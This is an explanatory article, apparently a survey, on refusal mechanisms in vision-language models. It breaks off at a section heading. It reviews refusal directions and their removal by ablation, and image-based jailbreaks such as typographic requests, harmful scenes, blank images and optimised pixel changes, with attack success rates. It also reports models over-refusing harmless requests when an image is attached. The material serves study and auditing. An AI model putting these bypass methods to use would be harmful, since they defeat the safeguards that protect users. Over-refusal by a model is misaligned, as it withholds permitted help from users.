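# The Internal Safety Mechanisms of Vision-Language Models and Why Images Make Them Hard to Audit

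## What is a vision-language model, and how is it trained to refuse?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can photograph a circuit board and ask which part has burnt out, or upload a page of a contract and ask what a clause means. Developers train these models to be helpful, but also to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon.

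The internal safety mechanisms of a VLM are the processes inside the network that cause it to refuse a request. They are separate from any filters that a company runs on the input or output. The mechanisms form during training, across billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes them by hand. In many VLMs, most of the training that shaped them used text alone. An auditor is anyone who has to judge whether a model's refusals will hold up in use. This judgment is difficult because the mechanisms are hard to read and because images reach them by a route that safety training covered thinly.

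### One image and one question

The easiest kind of VLM to understand is an adapted one, made by attaching a vision encoder to an already trained language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple and widely copied example. Suppose a user gives LLaVA a photograph of a kitchen shelf and asks which bottles to keep away from children.

The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of vectors. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, an earlier system trained to match images with captions. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and produces one vector for each. In LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*), the picture is 336 pixels on each side and each patch is 14 pixels on each side, so the grid has 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

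The language model cannot use these vectors as they come, because they have the wrong length and follow a different code. A projector, which is a single matrix in LLaVA and a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, converts each of them into a vector of the kind the language model takes in for a word. The results are the visual tokens. Meanwhile the question breaks up into text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each, its word embedding. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, describe the combined input as one long list, with the image first and the words after it:

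$$\text{input} = \big(\mathrm{proj}(\mathbf{v}_1), \dots, \mathrm{proj}(\mathbf{v}_m),\; \mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_n\big),$$

where **v**ᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch *i*, proj is the projector, *m* is the number of patches, and the **e**'s are the word embeddings of the question's *n* text tokens. With 576 visual tokens and a question of about 15 text tokens, the image fills some 97 percent of the sequence. The proportion varies between models. LLaVA-NeXT, a later relative, encodes up to five views of one picture, which *Don't Ask the LLM* puts at a maximum of 5 × 576 = 2,880 visual tokens. InternVL3.5 goes the other way: according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), it takes a 448-pixel picture, merges each 2 × 2 block of patches and passes on only 256.

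The whole sequence then enters the language backbone, the language model inside the VLM. The backbone is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector, called the hidden state, at every position in the sequence. An operation called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions, so the words of the question can take in information from the visual tokens. The final token can use information from the whole sequence. From its hidden state after the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible first word of the answer. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next word. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but" will probably be a refusal, which is why much of the research on refusal looks at the final token.

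### Which parts learn, and when

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. In the second, they trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 instructions about images, each paired with a good answer. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. Other developers train more of the model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises the recipe of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, in which the encoder is first trained the way CLIP was, and then all three parts are trained together on questions about images. A third stage adapts the model to long videos.

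| Part | LLaVA, stage 1 | LLaVA, stage 2 | Qwen2.5-VL, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | frozen | frozen | trained |
| Projector | trained | trained | trained |
| Language backbone | frozen | trained | trained |

LLaVA's second training stage used examples that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. The examples were 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning problems, and none of the three categories was meant to teach refusal. Any caution LLaVA had came mostly from Vicuna, the language model it was built on.

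Developers of natively multimodal models instead train one model on images and text together. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes a pure case, trained on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens, with a single layer that maps image patches to vectors in place of a pretrained vision encoder. In native training as *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it, the model sees interleaved images and text but is scored only on predicting the text tokens, so the learning signal still comes through language.

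Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, compared the two approaches under a fixed data budget. Mixing images in from the start preserved performance on text, while adding them late gave better results on image captions. The caption advantage of adding images late shrank with the inverse square root of model size, so a model four times as large had about half the advantage. The loss of text performance stayed roughly constant. These results favour native training for large models. However, the experiments measured how well models of up to 3.5 billion parameters predict text, and did not test refusal.

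The label "native" needs some care. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) count Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 as native, although both have a separate vision encoder, which they find is still the dominant design. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) puts Qwen3-VL among the models assembled from finished parts, and Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini among those that integrate vision from the beginning. For an auditor, the order of training is more informative than the label. LLaVA's backbone had finished its text training before it was trained on images. In a natively multimodal model, refusal training comes after the model has learned to handle images, which removes one possible source of trouble, but the refusal examples may still not have included any images.

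### Learning to refuse

A language model fresh from its first round of training continues text, harmful or not. Refusal comes from a later round, usually named post-training or alignment. In its supervised form, developers collect harmful requests, write a suitable refusal for each, and train the model to reproduce it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, give the objective as

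$$\min_\theta \; -\log p(R_\perp \mid x_{\mathcal{H}}; \theta),$$

where *x*_H is a harmful request, *R*_⊥ a refusal such as "I cannot help with that", and θ the weights of the model. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Training that raises the probability to 0.9 brings the loss down to 0.11.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. Annotators or another model choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. They should prefer a refusal when the request is harmful and a helpful answer when it is harmless. The preference for helpful answers limits over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Both methods score the model's output without specifying what it should detect in the input or how, so any internal computation that produces the right words on the training examples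 is sufficient.

Most of the early examples were text because harmful text requests are quick to write and several public collections of them exist. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that unsafe image-and-text examples are substantially harder to collect. They say that VLMs therefore typically inherit their safety from the backbone, with little dedicated multimodal training. The backbone's own safety can be modest. Zhou and colleagues found that Vicuna-7b-v1.5, the smaller of the two backbones of LLaVA-1.5, answered about 27 percent of harmful text requests with harmful content before anyone tampered with it, compared with 4 percent for Llama-2-7b-chat.

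Those percentages are attack success rates: the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. For a set *Q* of harmful requests and a judge *D* that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} D(\text{answer to } x).$$

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. It need not add up to 100 percent with the attack success rate. Out of 100 harmful requests, a model might refuse 70, answer 18 harmfully and give confused or irrelevant responses to the other 12, for a refusal rate of 70 percent and an attack success rate of 18 percent. The third group matters when requests include images, because a model that misreads an image may give a harmless answer without any safety mechanism having worked.

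Measured refusal rates also depend on how a study identifies refusals. Many studies count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, but warned that it does not show whether an answer is coherent or harmful, and they added a second model to classify the content.

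### Tools for looking inside

Refusal rates describe a model's behaviour. To study what produces that behaviour, researchers work with the model's hidden states. Each hidden state in a real model contains thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the final token's hidden state averages (5, 5) over requests that a model refuses and (2, 1) over requests that it answers. The difference of means is **r** = (3, 4), an arrow from the answered average to the refused average. Dividing **r** by its length, 5, gives an arrow of length one in the same direction, **r̂** = (0.6, 0.8). If a new request produces the hidden state **h** = (4, 3), its projection onto this direction, 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, measures how far it lies along the arrow. The refused average projects to 7 and the answered average to 2, so the new request is just on the refused side of the midpoint,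 4.5.

A linear probe makes a similar judgement with weights learned from labelled examples. It computes **w** · **h** + *b* and uses the sign of the result to choose a class. With **w** = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −4.5, the new request scores 0.3, so the probe classifies it as "refused". If a probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label, but the model may not use that information. If the harmful requests in the data are longer than the harmless ones, a probe can score well by detecting length. Even a probe that detects the right property may rely on values that no later layer uses.

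To show that something inside a model affects refusal, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Steering adds a vector to a hidden state. Adding **r** to the answered average (2, 1) gives the refused average, (5, 5), and if the model then declines harmless requests, the direction has some influence on refusal. Ablation removes a component of a hidden state or disables a part of the network. Removing the component of **h** along **r̂** leaves (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84), whose projection onto **r̂** is zero. Zhou and colleagues ablated attention heads, which are small units within a layer. For each harmful request, they disabled the head that scored highest on their measure of importance to refusal. This head held about 0.006 percent of the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat, and disabling it raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64.

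Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model refuses request A with probability 0.95 and request B with probability 0.05. A researcher runs B again, but at one layer replaces the final token's hidden state with the one from A. If the probability of refusal rises to 0.80, the copied state has carried over (0.80 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 83 percent, of the difference. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the information that determines refusal is located, but not how it got there.

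A strong intervention can push a hidden state to a value that no real input would produce, and the model's behavior there may have little relevance to ordinary use. Ablating a component may also change nothing because another component takes over its function.

### The refusal direction in text models

Arditi and colleagues applied difference of means, steering and ablation to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse from supervised examples and others from preference training. For each model, they averaged hidden states separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each position between the end of the user's words and the start of the answer. The difference between the two averages at each layer and position gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set.

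The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the chosen direction was ablated at every layer and position, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made models decline harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. Refusal had taken extensive training to instil, yet it seemed to depend on one direction among thousands.

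Another result in the same paper fits less neatly. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B without its refusal direction had an attack success rate of 62.9 percent when it ran with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). With its default system prompt, the rate was 4.4 percent, so the model still resisted most requests without the direction. Qwen 7B showed little difference, with a rate of 74.8 percent without a system prompt and 79.2 percent with one.

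Later, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until adding it caused refusals and ablating it removed them, while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible. They found several such directions, and also cones, each made up of a set of basis directions and every mixture that uses only positive amounts of each. All the mixtures in a cone control refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, because ablating one changes what later layers write along the other. They still found more than one independent direction under a stricter test that accounts for this interference.

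Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. Many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect. It increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Ablation separated the categories better. After the safety direction was removed, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities. Steering along one direction can evidently change a behaviour that has several sources, so successful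 steering is poor evidence that a researcher has found the whole mechanism.

It is also unclear what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, but their models refused nearly all of the first group and answered the second, so the difference between the groups' average hidden states could reflect harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's own words, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the final token of the prompt, a few formatting markers later, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

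The grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also ran an intervention. They added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more convincing because the model moved away from a word typical of refusals. The second is ambiguous because the model might say "No" either because its judgement had not changed or because the steering simply favoured negative words. *HARC* (2026) also supports the separation, finding that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are furthest apart in the late layers, and it reports the same overall structure in five model families.

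Refusal in text models is therefore partly legible, but it remains opaque to an auditor, who lacks an account of the computation from input to refusal good enough to predict which inputs it will fail on. Anyone can download an open model's weights, print every hidden state, and see that the model has refused, but these observations don't provide that account. Finding a direction that switches refusal on and off doesn't provide it either, because it doesn't show what the earlier layers respond to when they write along that direction. If an auditor measures a refusal rate of 99 percent on written requests, the result applies only to those requests and others close to them. The auditor still has to test whether a photograph that carries the same request triggers the same computation.

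## How much do images weaken refusals?

An image can repeat a harmful request, supply part of it, or have nothing to do with it. A refusal rate measured with images means little unless the reader knows which kind of image the test used.

### Ways an image can affect a refusal

| What the image shows | What the text asks | Where the harmful meaning is |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request in written words | Something neutral that points to the image | In the image, as readable text |
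| A harmful scene | Something neutral, or something openly harmful | In the image, as a depicted scene, and sometimes also in the text |
| Any picture, with pixel changes found by optimisation | Usually something openly harmful | Usually in the text |
| Nothing, or something irrelevant | Something openly harmful | In the text alone |
| Something harmless | Something harmless | Only in the combination (a combined hazard) |

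Typographic images show written requests that the user could have typed, and the model has to read them. A picture of a harmful scene may contain no words, so the model has to recognise what is happening. Both kinds of image test whether a model refuses harmful content that reaches it through visual tokens.

A blank or irrelevant picture tests whether the model still refuses a request when the text already justifies refusal but visual tokens are present. Optimised pixel changes deliberately target the same refusal. A search procedure adjusts the picture until the model becomes more likely to comply, although a person may see nothing unusual in it. The search usually needs more access to the model than an ordinary user has, so Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, treat such attacks as an upper bound and leave them out of their own experiments.

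### Early measurements

Some early results were large. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image to openly harmful text raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13 percent, which probably means percentage points. The requests came from HADES, a 2024 collection of harmful requests and matching images. A blank image contains no information about the request, so the model's refusals evidently depended on more than the meaning of its input. In LLaVA-1.5, even a blank image puts 576 visual tokens in front of the text.

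The picture's content also mattered. Wei and colleagues took harmful pictures from HADES and added random noise at four strengths, the strongest of which hid the picture completely. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave more harmful answers as more of the picture became visible.

Other early figures are harder to interpret. The HADES paper reported that its images increased harmful answers by 20 to 40 percentage points across several models. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the method also changed the text of the request. It typically replaced the name of a harmful act with "this activity" and left the picture to show which activity was meant. If the model then complies, the cause could be the picture or the loss of the alarming words. Wei and colleagues add that abstract harms such as fraud are difficult to infer from a picture, so a model may answer because it can't tell what the user wants.

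These measurements describe models like LLaVA, whose image training included no examples meant to teach refusal. They are a poor guide to newer models.

### Ten models under eight image conditions

To separate the effects of the image and the wording, a study has to vary them independently. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), which tested ten open VLMs of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They combined each of 472 harmful intents with three kinds of text and eight image conditions, which makes 24 combinations per intent and about 11,300 trials per model.

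The text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless request, or a fixed neutral query asking for the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a blank white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the harmful request shown in print, in handwriting or as a poster. GPT-4o classified each answer as a refusal or compliance.

The table below lists refusal rates, in percent, for openly harmful text. It leaves out noise, handwriting and posters, which mostly gave similar results.

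| Model | No image | Ordinary photo | Blank | Harmful scene | Printed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
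| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 81.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 77.3 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

Five models (Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, both versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and Gemma-4-31B) refused at least 94.5 percent of the requests under all eight conditions. The lowest rate was Gemma's with no image. With 472 requests, a rate near 90 percent has a sampling margin of roughly 2.7 points either way, so most of the differences within these five rows are too small to interpret.

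Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaved more like the early models. Its refusal rate fell from 90.7 percent without an image to 76.9 percent with an image of a harmful scene, so the number of requests it did not refuse rose from about 44 to about 109. In roughly half of the cases that changed, the model mentioned the image before complying. Li and colleagues suggest that the image reframed the request. An ordinary photograph left the rate unchanged, while a blank square lowered it by 5.5 points, far less than the rise reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

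In Qwen3-VL-2B, by contrast, images strengthened refusals. The model refused 85.6 percent of harmful requests without an image and more with any image, up to 99.3 percent with an ordinary photograph. An auditor who tested this model on text alone would underestimate how often it refuses when a user attaches a picture. Auditors therefore cannot assume that images will weaken refusals or strengthen them, even within one family of models.

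Images also lowered refusal rates in models other than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's rate fell by 11.4 points with either a harmful scene or a printed request, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 10.5 points with a printed request and slightly more with a handwritten one. In both cases the text still stated the harmful request openly, so refusal rates fell even though the images added evidence of harm.

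The choice of requests limits how far these figures generalise. Li and colleagues kept a request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, which removed 520 of 992 candidates. High refusal rates without an image therefore partly reflect this selection. The filter also removed many requests on which the models disagreed, and those may be the ones where an image could most easily change a model's decision.

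### Pictures of words and pictures of scenes

The other two kinds of text contain nothing harmful, so any harm has to come from the image. The refusal rates, again in percent, were:

| Model | Neutral query, harmful scene | Neutral query, printed request | Harmless request, no image | Harmless request, ordinary photo | Harmless request, harmful scene | Harmless request, printed harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
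| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 | 78.8 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3 | 72.3 | 6.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2 | 95.1 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.7 | 97.6 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50.8 | 93.9 | 2.7 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8 | 89.2 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 19.4 |
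| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.4 | 87.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1 | 99.5 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 32.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4 | 61.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

Under the neutral query, every model refused the printed request more often than the harmful scene, with average refusal rates of 87.5 percent for print and 65.3 percent for scenes. The query and the underlying intent were the same in both cases, so the main difference was the form of the image. Once a model has read a printed request, it has the same words that its text training taught it to refuse, whereas a scene provides no such words. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read from the image, and their experiments on individual neurons fit this interpretation.

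Ambiguous scenes may also explain part of the gap. A printed request states exactly what the user wants, but a scene can leave this unclear, especially for the abstract harms that Wei and colleagues describe. A model that sees two people at a desk and lists the steps of an office meeting has misunderstood the request, but it has not helped with fraud. The judge had only two labels, and its instructions counted a generic non-answer as a refusal, so it's unclear how it labeled such responses. A cleaner comparison would use only scenes from which people can reliably identify the harmful intent.

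Models can also refuse harmful scenes that contain no readable text. Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B each refused about nine in ten harmful scenes under the neutral query. The thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, refused only 50.8 percent of the scenes, while the ordinary version refused 93.4 percent, although both refused nearly all of the printed requests. Native multimodal training alone evidently doesn't ensure that a model refuses harmful scenes, since the four models that Li and colleagues class as natively multimodal (the Qwen3.5 pair, Gemma and GLM) include both the highest and the lowest refusal rates for scenes.

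In the columns for harmless requests, the model should usually answer. For example, it can safely give a bread recipe to someone who attaches a violent picture. Refusals in these columns are over-refusals, and a low refusal rate doesn't show that the model failed to notice the harm.

Averaged over the ten models, the over-refusal rate was 2.6 percent without an image, 13.9 percent with an ordinary photograph and 18.0 percent with a harmful scene. Adding an ordinary photograph therefore accounted for most of the increase, and the harmful content added only about four points. Printed harmful requests raised the average to 29.2 percent, which again suggests that words in a picture have more influence than a scene. The exceptions are the Qwen3.5 models, which refused somewhat more often with a harmful scene than with an ordinary photograph, but no more often with a printed harmful request.

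### Which properties of an image matter

Li and colleagues took most of their harmful scenes from MM-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark which showed that pictures related to a harmful request can compromise a model. Chen and colleagues tested four published families of attack, most of them more elaborate than such pictures. Their results, published in October 2026, cover 313 harmful requests on five main models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

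On most of these models, harmful requests rarely succeeded alone or with a harmless, unrelated picture. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 1.3 percent for bare requests, 0.0 percent with an unrelated picture, and 28.4 percent with images from one published attack. In the study, an attack consists of an image and an innocuous text, so the wording may account for part of that increase.

Success rates varied widely with the combination of attack and model. Across five attack configurations, they ranged from 0 to 83 percent on GPT-4o, from 0 to 32 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13 to 90 percent on Qwen3-VL-8B. The simplest attack, a picture of the written request, succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on GPT-4o and Claude but 73 percent on GLM.

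Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused at least 97 percent of openly harmful requests under every image condition. The two findings are compatible because a high refusal rate with one set of images is weak evidence of how the model will respond to other attacks, particularly when the text no longer states the harm.

Published attacks differ in many ways at once, so their success rates can't show which property of the image weakens refusals. Chen and colleagues therefore built pairs of conditions that used the same harmful instruction but different pictures. They measured several properties of each picture beforehand, and attributed a difference in attack success to a property only if the other measured properties were the same in both pictures.

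The researchers could isolate only one property by that rule, and only in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Attacks on this model worked better when the scenes in the image related to the request. Replacing those scenes with ones made for other requests lowered the attack success rate by about 12 points (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 17). The other four main models showed no significant effect. Wei and colleagues also list the image's relevance to the text among the known influences on attack success, so the direction of the result is unsurprising.

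Its cause is less certain. The exchanged scenes were unrelated to the request, but they came from harmful requests, so they may have made the model more cautious instead of merely removing some help. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control with harmless generated scenes, which Chen and colleagues list as future work.

Several other properties explained little. Measures of visual detail did not reliably distinguish attack images from harmless photographs, so a filter for unusually dense pictures would miss many attacks or block many ordinary images. Adding more distinct regions to an image had no detectable effect in the two models tested. Yet an incidental formatting difference between two versions of one attack was associated with a 19-point gap on Gemma-3-4B, larger than the effect of relatedness on Qwen3-VL-8B.

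The formatting result is a practical problem for auditors because a test set usually contains only one version of each image. The choice of judge is another source of error, since a second judge from a different developer gave success rates that differed from the first judge's by up to 18 points. Comparing rates within one study that uses the same judge throughout is safer than comparing them between studies.

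### Results for stronger models

Commercial models have improved since GPT-4o, but attacks through images still work. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier VLMs in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* and concluded that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful intent conveyed visually.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026), an outside evaluation, found that the models did well on standard benchmarks but substantially worse under adversarial testing. This was true for text alone as well as for text with images, so their weakness under attack is not specific to images.

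Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a set of tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images, scored by the share of answers that a classifier judges safe. GPT-6 Astra generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

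This is evidence of progress on image inputs, but it doesn't show how much images weaken the model's refusals. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare the same requests with and without their images, as Li and colleagues did. The score also counts misreadings that happen to be harmless.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, has sections on harmful requests and multimodal ability, but its table of contents lists no separate safety test for image inputs. The main test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of these requests. The figure was 99.53 percent on Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

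The system prompt cut the rate of harmful responses from about 5.3 percent to 0.5 percent. A change of that size could hide or exaggerate the effect of an image, so an auditor who compares requests with and without images has to use the same system prompt for both.

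## Can we read what an image becomes inside the model?

A refusal test shows whether a picture changed the answer, but not what the backbone received from it. A model that misses a hazard needs a different fix from one that detects it and answers anyway. To tell the two apart, researchers try to read the visual tokens, which is much harder than reading a prompt.

### Why an image has no dictionary

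A text prompt is still readable when it enters the backbone. LLaVA-1.5 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each with one fixed vector, so 15 whole numbers fully describe a 15-token question and can be turned back into words. The 576 visual tokens of a picture don't come from a fixed vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, each consists of 4,096 continuous values, or about 2.4 million for the whole picture.

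The continuous scale also allows changes that nobody can see. Someone who edits a prompt has to swap one token for another, and the swap shows up in the list of tokens. A pixel can change by a tiny amount. Take one patch of 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 values between 0 and 1, and suppose that the encoder multiplies each value by a weight *w*ₖ and adds up the results. If every value shifts by δ in the direction that its weight favours, the sum moves by

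$$\delta \sum_{k=1}^{588} |w_k|.$$

If every weight has size 0.05 and δ = 2/255, a change too small for a person to notice, the sum moves by about 0.23. Random shifts of the same size would typically move it by about 0.01, because they mostly cancel out. Later layers can amplify the change in the sum. Two pictures that look identical can therefore give the backbone quite different vectors, and an auditor who checks only the pictures cannot detect this.

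### Three ways to read a visual token

The simplest methods for reading visual tokens need no extra training. Each compares a token's hidden state with a set of vectors already paired with words and returns the highest-scoring words. The methods differ in which vectors they use.

The oldest idea is to use the model's own word embeddings, since the projector's job is to produce vectors that can stand beside them. For a hidden state **h** and the embedding **e**ᵥ of word *v*, the score is the cosine similarity:

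$$\cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{e}_v) = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{e}_v}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_v \rVert}.$$

If **h** = (3, 4), a word at (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and a word at (4, −3) scores 0, so the first word becomes the label.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, works from the other end of the network. After the last layer, a model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from any layer and position:

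$$p(v \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{w} \exp(\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{h})},$$

where **u**ᵥ is the row of the matrix for word *v*. In a vocabulary of three words with scores of 4, 2 and 1, the first word gets a probability of 0.84. Because the matrix exists to predict the next word, the result can be a continuation instead of a description. On a patch that showed the printed word "couch", Krojer and colleagues got "potato".

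Their own method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in context. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions of picture regions through the backbone and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers, with at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer. The score for a visual token *i* at layer ℓ′ against word *t* of description *j* at layer ℓ is

$$\cos\!\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell')}, \, \mathbf{r}_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\big).$$

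The two layers can differ. A patch from a church tower might be closest to the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", which is more informative than a word fragment.

### How much the lenses recover

Krojer and colleagues tried all three methods on 15 VLMs. They built nine by pairing each of three language models with each of three vision encoders and training only the projector, on detailed captions. The other six were finished models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

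For each sampled patch, GPT-5 received the five best-matching words and the picture with the patch's region marked. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word named something visible there, expressed a related idea, or described something elsewhere in the picture. To check GPT-5's judgments, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases by hand. GPT-5 agreed with their labels 84.4 percent of the time (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68).

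Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens made 68 percent of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32 percent for word embeddings and 24 percent for the logit lens. A learned correction to the logit lens, known as the tuned lens, didn't close the gap. The percentages of interpretable tokens in four of the purpose-built models were:

| Vision encoder | Language model | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
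|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B | 77.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| SigLIP | Qwen2-7B | 74.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| CLIP | OLMo-7B | 72.3 | 34.3 | 25.2 |
| SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B | 62.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

The DINOv2 row is the most surprising because that encoder learned from pictures without captions. A projector can apparently connect the encoder's output to language well enough for the patches to resemble words. Even a purely linear projector gave almost the same share of interpretable tokens when pairing OLMo with CLIP.

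The headline average overstates the results for the models people use. The six finished models averaged about 58 percent, ranging from 86 percent for Molmo-7B-D down to 33 to 35 percent for the two models of around 33 billion parameters. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced much of the shortfall in the weaker models to a flaw in the measuring tool, in which a few stored word states were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling every dimension to a common mean and spread removed these false matches, and 50 to 80 percent of tokens were then interpretable at every layer.

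The criterion is also fairly generous, since one suitable word in five is enough. A projector trained for only 100 steps, which had learned almost nothing, still scored about 12 percent, and that is a better baseline than zero for judging the other figures.

### Images enter as words in context

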